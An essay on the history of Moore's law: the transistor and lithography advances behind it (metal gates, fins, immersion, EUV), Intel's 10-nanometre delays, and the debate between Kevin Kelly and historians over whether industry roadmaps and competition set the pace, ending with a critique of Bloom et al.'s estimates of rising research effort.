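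The silicon gate turned out to be causing the trouble, so Intel replaced it with metal, using a different metal for each of the two types of transistor on a chip. Some metals could not survive the heat of a later manufacturing step, so Intel decided to add the gates after that step, and to do so in all its next processors. Its engineers called the decision "a gutsy call" in IEEE Spectrum (2007). Production began in 2007.

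In July 2006, Dennard, Cai and Kumar still wrote that the insulator could not get thinner unless a solution of this kind succeeded. Intel already had working memory chips with the new gates by then, so their doubt may partly reflect Intel's secrecy. By 2003, researchers at other companies and universities had also settled on materials containing hafnium, so somebody else would probably have solved the problem, though perhaps not by 2007.

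Engineers next changed the transistor's shape. In a flat transistor, the gate covers only the top of the channel. As the channel gets shorter, the gate loses control of the silicon furthest from it, and current leaks underneath. By 2012 Intel was selling chips in which the channel stood up as a thin fin, with the gate around three sides. The better control let engineers lower the voltage a little further, and upright fins also take up less room. In the newest transistors, which Samsung put into production in 2022, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

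### Finer lines from the same light

None of this helps unless manufacturers can print the pattern. The finest lines they can print in one exposure are about this wide:

line width = k₁ × wavelength / (n × sin θ)

Here θ is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens focuses on the wafer, n measures how strongly the material between lens and wafer bends light, and k₁ depends on the mask, the light-sensitive coating and the illumination. For evenly spaced lines, k₁ can't go below 0.25. Lin's *Immersion & EUV Lithography* lists the four ways to improve resolution that follow from the formula: a wider cone, a shorter wavelength, a lower k₁ or a higher n.

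Around 2000 the industry planned to shorten the wavelength of the light used to print chips from 193 nanometres to 157. This required new lenses, masks and coatings, all of which proved difficult to develop, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *ArF immersion scanner*. The alternative was to keep the 193-nanometre light and put water under the lens. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for this light, so the light prints as though its wavelength were 134 nanometres, which is shorter than the 157 originally planned.

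Engineers had proposed the idea several times since the 1980s, according to *Immersion lithography* (2008), but by the end of the 1990s they had almost forgotten it because other methods seemed more promising. Two researchers revived it in 2001. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, proposed it for production in 2002, after the industry had spent heavily on the 157-nanometre plan.

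Hofman (2023), in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*, argues that without this technique chips might have stopped improving at the 65-nanometre generation. Hofman wrote for ASML, the Dutch company that sells most lithography machines. Nobody knows what the other plan would have achieved with more time and money, but the episode does show that the industry could back the wrong method for years and still recover.

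Immersion had a limit too. The best lenses reach an n × sin θ of 1.35, so the formula gives lines no narrower than about 36 nanometres. To print finer patterns, chipmakers used multiple patterning. The simplest version splits a dense pattern between two masks and prints them in turn, so the lines of the second fall in the gaps of the first. Each extra round takes time and creates another chance of error. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, cites an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps this way, compared with nine using a much shorter wavelength. These extra steps are a large part of why silicon became more expensive in Mack's example.

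### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, a fourteenth that of the older light. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each 30 micrometres wide, and the hot tin gives off the light. Because air and glass both absorb EUV light, the process takes place in a vacuum, and the machine uses nearly flawless mirrors instead of lenses to carry the pattern to the wafer. A machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has 100,000 parts.

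Few people believed in the idea at first. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented his first results in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe that he had made an image. That year, researchers at Bell Labs in the US proposed similar work to the government. The reviewers replied that silicon circuits would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres (100 nanometres). Seventeen years later, Intel was making chips of the 90-nanometre generation.

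American government laboratories took up the work in the late 1980s. One of the first groups came from a laser fusion programme. The US Department of Energy funded a national programme from 1994, but ended the funding a few years later as part of wider budget cuts. Intel, which had put in $200 million in 1992, paid to keep the researchers together.

Intel's managers disagreed about going further with EUV. According to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile published by SPIE, the society for optical engineers, research director John Carruthers proposed a billion-dollar bet on EUV, and chief executive Andy Grove pounded the table in anger. Moore saw no alternative, and Grove eventually agreed. In 1997 Intel and several other companies formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the government laboratories. The same year, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors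 to existing lithography, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions.

Japan and Europe set up EUV programmes in 1998 with direct government funding. ASML led the European one and joined the American consortium in 1999, after promising to build a factory in the United States and buy 55% of its parts there. The US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese toolmakers. The consortium's former head later wrote that this refusal had prevented strong competition in EUV.

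EUV LLC hoped to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. Its programme, planned for three years, took six and produced a prototype (Gwyn and Wurm 2008, *EUV LLC*). The light was still too weak, and nobody could reliably make masks without defects. Immersion had also made EUV less urgent. In 2005 one conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever make a profit with EUV. The same year, the US military's research agency ended a lithography programme that had cost about $1 billion over 14 years.

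Most companies also had less to spend on research, because global chip sales fell 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001. Intel could keep funding research because its personal computer business stayed very profitable. It bought $90 million of bonds from the Japanese toolmaker Nikon, partly to keep Nikon working on EUV, and invested $20 million in Cymer, which was developing the light source.

ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006. Canon had dropped out by 2009, and Nikon followed in 2011. By 2012 ASML was also running short of cash. That year, in exchange for shares, Intel committed $4 billion to it, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer, and together with the German laser company Trumpf they finally made the light bright enough. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV in 2019, 15 years after the consortium's target.

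EUV shows how much a single step could depend on a few people and one rich company. Without Intel's money, the American researchers might have dispersed in the 1990s, and it is far from clear that the Japanese or European programmes would have succeeded without them. But multiple patterning kept chip density rising during those 15 years, though at a higher cost.

### Intel falls behind

Intel itself had trouble with multiple patterning. It planned to start selling chips from its 10-nanometre node, or generation of manufacturing technology, in 2016, but postponed them to 2017 and then postponed them again. It sold a small batch in 2018 and did not sell them in volume until 2019. By then TSMC had been mass-producing chips on its 7-nanometre node for more than a year. The two nodes packed transistors about equally densely despite their names, which no longer correspond to any particular measurement.

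Intel had tried to do too much at once. It aimed for 2.7 times the density of its previous node, when the usual goal was about double, and tried to do this without EUV. That required four or more rounds of patterning on some layers and new materials for some of the wiring, and too many chips came out defective. In 2018 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, acknowledged that the target had been too ambitious.

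TSMC faced the same physical limits, and its first 7-nanometre chips also relied on immersion lithography and multiple patterning, so better machines don't explain its lead over Intel. TSMC had taken smaller steps, making a 10-nanometre node first. Intel's previous node had gone on sale in 2014, so the 2.7-fold gain took Intel five years, equivalent to doubling every three and a half years.

Staying on the trend was not inevitable for Intel, even with decades of experience and plenty of money. The industry as a whole was affected much less, because TSMC could make chips for companies such as Apple and AMD. Mokyr's point that individuals are replaceable applies to companies too, but only while others can take their place. The number of companies making the most advanced chips has fallen to three as factories have become more expensive.

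### Room to shrink

Many of the solutions had existed for years before anyone used them in mass production:

| Technology | Early proposal or demonstration | Mass production |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | 1980s | about 2007 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2022 |
| Fin-shaped transistor | 2000 or earlier | 2012 |

These dates give some support to the idea of a fixed path, because they show that engineers weren't relying on a lucky discovery just before each deadline. Physics allowed transistors to be much smaller, people already knew of several ways to shrink them, and companies turned to the harder methods as the easier ones ran out.

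But the table includes only the ideas that worked. Lithography with X-rays, electrons, ions and 157-nanometre light was also physically possible, and large companies funded it. Most of these methods failed because they were too slow or unreliable to be worth using in a factory, which is hard to know without years of trying. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an online forum, similarly says that engineers knew about the limits long in advance but were much less sure that anyone would find a way past them.

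The stall in clock speeds after the mid-2000s is the best evidence that effort alone was not enough. Chipmakers had strong reasons to keep raising clock speeds, because faster processors had sold well for decades and would have sped up every existing program. They had more money and better tools than in the 1990s, but they could not make faster-clocked chips at a price and temperature that ordinary buyers would accept. The same companies kept increasing the number of transistors, because they had not yet reached a physical limit there.

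## Did the chip industry follow Moore's law or make it happen?

Engineers could keep shrinking transistors because they had not yet reached physical limits, but that doesn't explain why they kept to a timetable. Kevin Kelly and a few others think the timetable came from the technology and companies followed it. Most historians of technology think the industry chose the timetable and then organised itself to meet it.

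### The case that companies followed

Some of the curves Kelly collected began long before anyone treated them as targets. He notes on The Technium that the density of data on magnetic disks began to rise exponentially in 1956. That was nearly a decade before Moore's article and about fifty years before anyone named a law for disks.

Even well-informed engineers didn't expect chips to improve as fast as they did. Kelly quotes Moore recalling a 1964 conference where executives made forecasts for about ten years ahead. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates (small groups of transistors that each carry out one logical step) on a single wafer. Moore's team was struggling to make a handful and thought this ridiculous. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the whole industry would make 750 million gates a year, which seemed huge to Moore. The forecasts were inconsistent,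 since 3,000 of Knowles's wafers would have met the world's demand. Knowles was right, and Haggerty's total was far too low. If progress depended on people believing in it, it is hard to explain how the industry reached a figure that Moore himself had considered absurd.

Experts also repeatedly predicted that the trend would soon end. IBM scientists gave it ten more years in 1978, and another ten in 1988. Moore expected it to stop at the 250-nanometre generation, which the industry passed in 1997. If confidence kept the trend going, these forecasts should have slowed it somewhat.

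Kelly then asks why faith hasn't worked elsewhere. Investors wanted solar cells and batteries to improve as chips did, but neither had come close when he wrote, around 2009. His example is weaker now because solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, halving in price every three years, while governments subsidised buyers and Chinese factories expanded. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* lists solar cells and batteries beside chips as technologies whose costs fall with experience.

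*Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, an article in Scientific American, presents the views of Walden Rhines, the former head of Mentor Graphics, a company that makes software for designing chips. Rhines treats Moore's law as a special case of the learning curve, also called the experience curve. He plots the cost of a switch against the total number ever made, from mechanical switches through vacuum tubes to transistors, and the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Rhines thinks it doesn't matter how engineers cut the cost, "only that we inevitably do since we always have".

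As with any experience curve, costs fall steadily over time only if production keeps growing exponentially. Rhines expects that it will because cheaper switches attract new uses, but this is an assumption about customers, not a property of silicon. He also counts each bit of memory as a switch. In the mid-1990s manufacturers made about as many logic gates as memory bits, but twenty years later 99.6% of the switches they made were memory. The average cost of a switch is therefore almost no guide to the cost of processors, and Rhines concedes that the cost of logic had begun to fall more slowly.

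Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing at the Smithsonian Institution, made a more modest case in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005). Most of his colleagues reject determinism, but he thought it described at least chips well, because their density had risen so steadily through decades of political and economic upheaval. The dot-com crash supports him. Chip sales fell sharply, yet the 90-nanometre generation followed the 130-nanometre one after two years, on schedule. But Intel kept spending about $4 billion a year on research even though its profits fell by almost 90% in 2001, so the crash doesn't show that the trend could have survived a shortage of research money at the leading firm.

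Kelly's argument is weakest on the rates. He notes that the power of processors doubled every 21 months and the density of memory every 16, and concludes that the difference must come from the technologies themselves, because the same financial system and engineering culture produced both. But companies in one economy can spend different amounts on two products, and the rate can change within one technology. IBM's disks improved four times as fast in the late 1990s as they had in the 1980s. Kelly also treats his curves as separate evidence, since Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate and Rob Carlson both told him that their trends didn't depend on chips. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the growth of the internet, disagreed. He thought the trends drew on the same basic science, and doubted that the others could go on for long if chips stopped improving.

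### The case that the industry made it happen

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), accepts that technologies often improve in persistent patterns. He objects to calling these patterns "natural", because the word is ambiguous. It can mean that something happens when people carry on as usual, or it can make the determinist claim that it would happen whatever they did.

MacKenzie explains the persistence of such trends by how companies make decisions. Managers follow routines and rules of thumb, such as "double the density in the next generation", and look for alternatives only when the results disappoint them. They cannot simply pick the research that will earn the most, as an economics textbook may assume, because they would have to know the results in advance. If engineers expect a trend to last, they and their employers invest in it. Other approaches then get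 less money and make less progress, which makes the favoured one look even better.

One of MacKenzie's examples is the laser gyroscope, which uses light to measure how an aircraft turns. A review in Books & Culture says he concluded that it came to dominate aircraft navigation largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy. But MacKenzie doesn't think expectations free companies from the need to make a profit. When another historian argued that American manufacturers had automated their machine tools to control workers rather than to increase profit, MacKenzie replied that such firms would shrink or die unless something protected them from competition. The same must apply to Moore's law, since a company that spent heavily to double transistor density would soon have given up if customers had not paid for the result.

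The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed the law as a tool to push Fairchild's and Intel's engineers, sell the companies' chips and beat competitors. Intel couldn't keep pace with the law by itself, because it bought its materials and machines from suppliers. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry, and later helped turn it into an official schedule.

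Moore, however, said he didn't think anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast, or even paid attention to it. Lécuyer drew on Moore's papers as well as interviews, and people often forget how calculating they were. Both accounts could be true if the law guided Intel's staff for years before outsiders took it seriously. In that case, the law can't explain much of the industry's progress before it became widely known in the 1980s.

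In IEEE Spectrum, Cyrus Mody explains why the industry later needed a common schedule. He describes how Fairchild and Intel cut back on basic research and kept their scientists close to the factory, so that a result could become a product within months. Intel left long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA. Other chipmakers copied this successful model and relied increasingly on equipment makers, universities and governments for research. By then no single company could see everything the next generation of chips required, let alone control it.

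Mody also explains why Moore's law can feel like a law of nature to the people who maintain it. The head of a chip company can't easily slow down, because he believes his suppliers and competitors won't, and they believe the same about him. They all experience the pace as imposed from outside, even though they all help to keep it up. This answers Kelly's puzzle about how such a regular curve could emerge from uncoordinated competition.

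Historians are generally suspicious of claims of inevitability. *Technology and the Production of Difference* attributes this suspicion to their study of inventors, entrepreneurs and marketers as well as buyers, and of each machine as part of a larger system. The historian Thomas Misa (2019) looks for a middle ground, treating Moore's law as the product of an era, from 1975 to 2005, whose social and economic structures favoured some technologies over others.

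### Japanese memory chips

Competition could also have kept chipmakers on schedule without a shared belief in Moore's law. Until the late 1970s, American firms made nearly all the world's chips, and few of them made the same products. If the few companies working on a new memory chip ran late, customers waited, and that generation of chips arrived late.

Japan changed this. In 1974 the president of Japan's national telephone company thought it was three years behind the United States in the most advanced chips. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government ran a joint research programme with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi. The government paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost, and the companies became much better at manufacturing.

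The next important product was the 64-kilobit DRAM chip. Most American firms tried to get ahead by using new designs and processes they would need for the following generation, and nearly all of them hit unexpected problems. The Japanese firms made modest improvements to their existing 16-kilobit chips and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by hurriedly redesigning their chips at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

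Being late was expensive because memory chips quickly become cheaper to make as a factory produces more of them. The first company to sell a new chip could increase production, cut its costs and lower its price. A latecomer had to match that price while its own costs were still high. Firms could also lose by being too ambitious, as the Americans did when they delayed their chips to add better technology and let competitors with simpler ones take the market.

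Without Japanese competition, the 64-kilobit generation would probably have arrived about two years late, at a time when new generations normally appeared every two to three years. Kelly argues that if everyone lost faith in Moore's law, a single maverick could push ahead and restart the race. Japanese firms played a similar part in about 1980, but only because they and their government had spent years catching up. The episode supports the view that companies are replaceable, provided that others have already invested in developing the ability to replace them.

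### How the roadmaps worked

Japan's success alarmed the US government. In 1987 it agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers with a budget of $200 million a year. SEMATECH increasingly worked on the machines and materials that its members bought from suppliers. It also became the main organiser of the industry's technology roadmaps.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, held a large workshop in 1992 and published the first official national roadmap in 1994. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes the method. Participants first agreed on the performance that future products and processes should reach. They then listed the technologies that might achieve it, with milestones for each, and chose a common path for research.

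A maker of light-sensitive coatings could look up how fine a line its coating would have to print, and in which year, without knowing what Intel or Texas Instruments planned to sell. This mattered because a supplier gains nothing by finishing early if the matching lens or mask isn't ready. Raj Gupta, who ran the chemical company Rohm and Haas, told an interviewer that the SIA's planners specified how new materials needed to perform and by what date. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) adds that the planners looked for "showstoppers", missing pieces that could delay everything else, and directed more research towards them.

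Competition law normally forbids rival companies from agreeing on a pace, but a US law of the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited protection. In 1998 the chip industries of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the American industry in writing an international roadmap. Its working groups, which eventually numbered 17, looked about 15 years ahead and revised their tables every other year. By 2003 they involved 936 companies.

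The pace did increase in these years. Under William Spencer, who took over in 1992, SEMATECH set out to shorten the interval between nodes from three years to two. If each node doubles transistor density, the shorter interval raises annual growth in density from 26% to 41%, and growth over ten years from tenfold to 32-fold. The 250-nanometre node arrived a year ahead of the 1994 roadmap, and the industry kept to two-year intervals for several generations after that. The transistor areas that Soft Machines plotted halve every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, which fits the faster schedule.

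The 1994 roadmap scheduled a new node every three years. It switched to a two-year interval only in 1997, after companies had already beaten the three-year schedule. If the roadmap had been a simple self-fulfilling prophecy, nodes would have kept arriving every three years. Instead, companies treated the published date as their rivals' pace and tried to beat it. Moore gave the same explanation, saying that once the industry recognised the three-year cycle, firms moved to two years "to get a bit ahead of the competition".

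Flamm credits both the coordination and the competition, not the roadmaps alone. He wasn't a neutral judge, because he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms while at the US Department of Defense. He also collected price data that help to separate the causes. The figures below are average yearly price changes, adjusted for quality.

| Product | 1991–1995 | 1995–1999 |
|---|---|---|
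| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| DRAM | −8% | −53% |
| Thyristors and rectifiers | −1% | −13% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
| Digital bipolar chips | +5% | −4% |

The last three rows are mostly older or simpler parts that didn't need the newest nodes. Thyristors and rectifiers, for example, control large electric currents and gain little from finer lines. Prices for these parts still began to fall faster after 1995, so some of the change must have come from something other than the shorter interval, such as weaker demand or too many factories. Price declines for microprocessors and memory chips, which did use the newest nodes, sped up far more, as we'd expect if the shorter interval mattered. But memory prices swing so widely that the DRAM figure probably exaggerates its effect.

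Once the industry had adopted the two-year cycle, companies found it hard to leave. Flamm reports repeated calls to slow down, because research and new factories cost so much that a longer cycle would have raised profits. No company acted on these calls while its rivals seemed likely to keep up the pace.

The planners published the last international roadmap in 2016. Intel had already postponed its 10-nanometre chips by then, and TSMC went on introducing new nodes afterwards, so neither company's record suggests that losing the shared target slowed progress. But this is weak evidence about what the roadmap contributed in the 1990s, when many more companies had to coordinate. By 2016 only a few companies made the most advanced chips and only one sold EUV machines, so they could plan with each other directly.

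### Targets the industry missed

The roadmaps also contained targets that nobody met, because a shared expectation can direct money towards a problem but can't make it solvable. The 2001 edition projected that the fastest circuits on a chip would run at more than 11 gigahertz, or 11 billion steps a second, by 2010. Processors on sale that year ran at 3 or 4 gigahertz. The same experts had set the speed and density targets through the same process, and the companies involved had strong reasons to meet the speed target, but heat and leaking current stopped them.

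This also makes it harder to interpret the targets that the industry did meet. A company that hits an ambitious target while its rivals fail has probably done something exceptional, but if a dozen companies reach the same target at about the same time, it may have been fairly easy for anyone with enough money. Companies beat the 1994 schedule by a year, so that schedule, at least, had some slack.

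Kryder suggested to Kelly that doubling every year or two is mostly a result of how companies work. It takes one or two years to design, test and manufacture an improved product. A fivefold gain in that time is very hard, but "almost any engineer can deliver a factor of two". This would explain why Kelly found similar doubling times in chips, disks and communications. But it requires a technology that can still be improved by a factor of two, and most can't be. As Kelly points out, the fuel efficiency of car engines hasn't grown exponentially, even though many good engineers have worked on them.

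### Trends that stopped

Kelly opens his essay with a curve that seemed to predict the space age. According to the writer Damien Broderick, US Air Force researchers in 1953 plotted the speed of the fastest aircraft and found that machines should reach orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Kelly takes this as a sign that a curve can reveal what experts can't see.

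The numbers in the essay don't produce that forecast. The speed record rose from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, doubling about every 11 years. At that rate, aircraft would have reached the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 28,000 km/h, in about 2003. Starting the line with the Wright brothers' first flight, at 6.8 km/h, moves the date to 1983. The forecasters must have assumed that the growth would speed up, or counted rockets, which already flew much faster than any aeroplane. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket it had built to carry nuclear weapons.

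Aeroplanes themselves soon stopped getting faster. The American SR-71 spy plane set a record of about 3,500 km/h in 1976, and no crewed jet has beaten it since. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2011) gives three reasons: people objected to sonic booms, supersonic aircraft burned too much fuel, and materials couldn't withstand the heat at very high speeds. Only the heat was strictly a physical limit. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but too few people would pay for it, and most countries didn't want it overhead. Designers turned to making aircraft larger, cheaper to run and safer.

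Kelly argues that progress in aircraft stalled while chips kept improving because making something faster or larger takes more energy, while making it smaller takes less. He concludes that only technologies that shrink can improve exponentially for long. This fits Dennard scaling well, but he already knew which trends had lasted when he proposed it, so the explanation needs to be tested against later developments.

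Hard disks provide such a test. A disk stores each bit as the direction of magnetism in a small patch of its surface, so raising the density of data means shrinking the patches. By Kelly's reasoning, density should have kept rising, and Kryder told him that disks would outlast flash memory, which stores data on chips. Disks' performance for their price was then improving by about 40% a year, a rate that gives a 29-fold gain over a decade. Soon afterwards, the growth in density slowed to roughly 10 or 15% a year, which gives only a three- or fourfold gain over the same period.

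The main obstacle was heat. When magnetic grains become too small, ordinary warmth can reverse their magnetism and erase the data. Engineers can use a material that holds its magnetism more firmly, but then the disk's write head can't reverse it either. One solution is to heat each spot with a tiny laser while writing, but manufacturers needed many years to make that reliable. Meanwhile, flash makers got around their own limit by stacking 32 or more layers of memory cells in one chip, as Rhines describes in Scientific American.

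Progress in disks slowed even though they had shrunk as chips did, had improved exponentially for more than fifty years and had a named law. Flash kept improving by a method that didn't require smaller cells. Both outcomes count against Kelly's explanation, but they don't clearly support the historians, because disk companies had less reason to spend heavily just as physics made progress harder. Mergers had left only three large manufacturers, and many customers were switching to flash.

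### Studying only the survivors

Kelly says he gathered as many examples of current exponential progress as he could find, and that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady. But such a collection leaves out every trend that began the same way and then failed.

A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 100 technologies start out improving exponentially, and that in every five-year period each has a 20% chance of stalling, because money runs out, customers lose interest or engineers get stuck. The share that lasts fifty years is:

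0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

About 11 of the 100 would have lasted fifty years without stalling. Anyone who examined only those 11 would see remarkable regularity and might look for a deep cause, even though each could have stalled at any time.

This problem affects Moore's law less than most, since Moore published his forecast in advance and was roughly right for decades. But people remember his forecast because it turned out right, and few remember the one Haggerty made the year before.

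Changing the measure has a similar effect. Kelly expects that when transistor density stops growing, people will start to care about something else and plot that instead. Camera makers raced to add pixels until buyers had enough, then competed on low-light performance. "Moore's Law — redefined — will never end," he writes. This is a reasonable description of how people's interests shift, and people have redefined the law several times. But no evidence could disprove it as a claim about inevitability, because something will always be improving.

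### What would settle the question

A decisive test would need two chip industries that had the same scientific knowledge but couldn't see each other's products. Only one would plan around a published target. Researchers would have to record what each industry spent and choose their measure before seeing any results. If both industries doubled density at the same rate on different budgets, that would be strong evidence for a fixed path. If the one without a target fell behind on equal spending, the historians would have the better case.

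The Soviet chip industry was not an independent test of whether the trend was inevitable, because it was not cut off from the West. Its engineers copied Western chips, including Intel's 8080 microprocessor, and its spies obtained Western equipment and documents. An industry that copies another after a constant delay will have the same doubling time, whatever caused the original trend, so a Soviet exponential curve would not show that the path was fixed. Kelly guesses that Soviet engineers would have found the same exponential trend, perhaps more slowly, and Bits&Chips extends Rhines's argument to hypothetical Soviet engineers cut off from the West, but neither offers any data.

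By most Western accounts, the Soviet lag behind Western chips grew in the 1980s, although the state badly wanted better chips and its engineers could see what was possible. If the lag grew from four years to eight over a decade, for example, Soviet engineers would have covered six years of Western progress in ten, and a two-year doubling time would have become 3.3 years. The growing lag suggests that knowing what was possible was not enough to keep up. But Soviet factories lacked good suppliers, commercial customers and domestic rivals all at once, so we can't tell from their difficulties which of these mattered most.

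Studying changes of pace within one industry avoids some of these problems, because the physics stays the same. IBM raised its target for disk density in 1990, but it did so because its competitors were already moving faster. SEMATECH's 1992 decision to aim for two-year nodes is more useful, because it came before the acceleration and before the official roadmap adopted that pace. But the target coincided with public money, a reorganised consortium and the threat from Japan. To separate out the target's effect, we would need to know how much more the industry was spending by the time each new node appeared.

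## How much effort did each doubling take?

The best-known figures on the chip industry's research spending come from a study by Bloom and colleagues, released in 2017 and published in 2020. By their main estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, or about 14% more effort for each doubling than for the one before. Critics dispute both the number and the method. Even if the number is right, it doesn't show whether the extra effort caused the progress or the profits from progress paid for the effort.

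### Eighteen times the researchers

In the study's equation, growth equals research productivity times research effort. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment worldwide. They included early leaders that later faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would have made the early effort look too small and the rise too steep.

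They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. Suppose a company raises its research budget from $10 million to $100 million while graduates' pay rises from $20,000 to $100,000. Its spending has grown tenfold, but its effort has only doubled, from 500 researchers to 1,000. They divided by wages because they wanted to know whether a fixed number of people can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate, and a fixed team costs more each year as salaries rise, even though its effort stays the same.

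The calculation uses a growth rate of 35% a year, the continuous rate that matches a two-year doubling. If growth stayed the same while research effort rose 18-fold, productivity per researcher must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. If researchers in 2014 had been as productive as those in 1971, transistor counts would have doubled about every 40 days.

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with different rules about whose research to count:

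| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in productivity | Years for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: each firm's spending, scaled by the share of its patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 |
| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 |
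| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |

The last two rows are the least informative. In 1971 Intel was three years old and did 0.4% of the industry's research, so a 347-fold rise mostly reflects the company's own growth. The other rows show rises of 8-fold to 26-fold, so each doubling took 10% to 16% more effort than the last.

### Problems with the measurements

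Bloom and colleagues measured effort but assumed that transistor counts grew 35% every year, because a graph of the counts looked roughly straight to them. This is a reasonable average, since transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2000. Bloom and colleagues also argue, correctly, that any recent slowdown would strengthen their result. If growth had halved by 2014, productivity would have fallen 36-fold.

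But a constant growth rate leaves out changes of pace, which are the best evidence about what effort can do. In the 1990s chipmakers went from introducing a new node every three years to every two. According to the equation, that takes an immediate 50% increase in effort if productivity stays the same. The study can't show whether effort rose that much, because it uses the same growth rate throughout. The graph also shows transistors per chip, which Bloom and colleagues call density, so some of the growth came from larger chips.

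Deciding which research was aimed at Moore's law is harder still. About 75% of Intel's patents were in semiconductors in 1970, but only 8% were by 2010, when the company was also working on many other things. The narrow measure counts only the same share of Intel's research spending. This may undercount the spending on semiconductors, since a software patent can cost far less to produce than a transistor patent.

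The sample also mixes companies that do very different work. A post on the blog Nintil questions whether firms such as Broadcom and Analog Devices have ever made a chip that belongs on a graph of Moore's law. The post repeats the calculation with only TSMC, which manufactures chips without designing them, and the equipment makers. Their research spending rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015 while graduates' pay nearly doubled, so research effort rose about eightfold.

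This eightfold rise took 20 years, while the study's narrow estimate, which the post treats as a match, covers 43. The rise works out to about 10% a year, which is faster than the main estimate. Some of that growth probably came from TSMC taking over manufacturing, and the research that went with it, from companies that used to do their own.

Researchers can also duplicate each other's work, so twice as many people produce less than twice as many ideas. Economists allow for this by raising effort to a power below one. With a power of 0.75, an 18-fold rise in researchers counts as about a ninefold rise in useful effort. The narrower estimate of an eightfold rise counts as about fivefold, so productivity still falls substantially in both cases.

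### What is an idea?

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) raises a more basic objection, about how the original study defines an idea. Nobody can count ideas directly, so Bloom and colleagues define one as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. Under that definition, going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 takes as many ideas as going from 2 billion to 4 billion.

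If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the second step takes a million times as many ideas as the first. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. There were only 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher was adding about 64,000 times as many transistors. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold or rose 64,000-fold, depending on how it is defined.

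I think the percentage definition is better for chips. Immersion lithography, for example, fits about twice as many components in the same area, whether the chip holds a thousand transistors or a billion, because a finer pattern shrinks all of them together. An idea that added a fixed number of transistors, such as 5,000, to any chip would be very strange.

The definition also matters less if the question is about growth. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title would in some ways be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Guzey and colleagues agree that answering that question requires only the growth rate and the number of researchers. Their objection therefore counts against the claim that engineers were running out of ideas, but not against the claim that the exponential trend needed more and more people.

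They do challenge that second claim separately, by listing four assumptions that would together make the 18-fold rise disappear:

| Assumption | Remaining rise in effort |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 18-fold |
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Half of the rest was for other products, such as solar cells and sensors | 4-fold |
| The average researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, because the most talented people went into software | None |
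| Older, more bureaucratic companies made research twice as hard | Effort halved |

Only the first step uses measured data, and Bloom and colleagues had already taken it in their narrow estimate. The second is a reasonable guess. The third depends on how well pay reflects talent. Bloom and colleagues argue that less talented researchers earn less, so dividing by wages corrects for a decline in talent. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average male graduate earned about $20,500.

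The last two assumptions also affect what the result means, but not whether effort was needed. If talented people left and companies became slower, chips may not have become any harder to improve, but keeping the trend going still required paying for more researchers. The difference matters to an economist who wants to know whether the cause was physical limits or poor management, but much less to someone asking whether the trend would have continued on a fixed budget.

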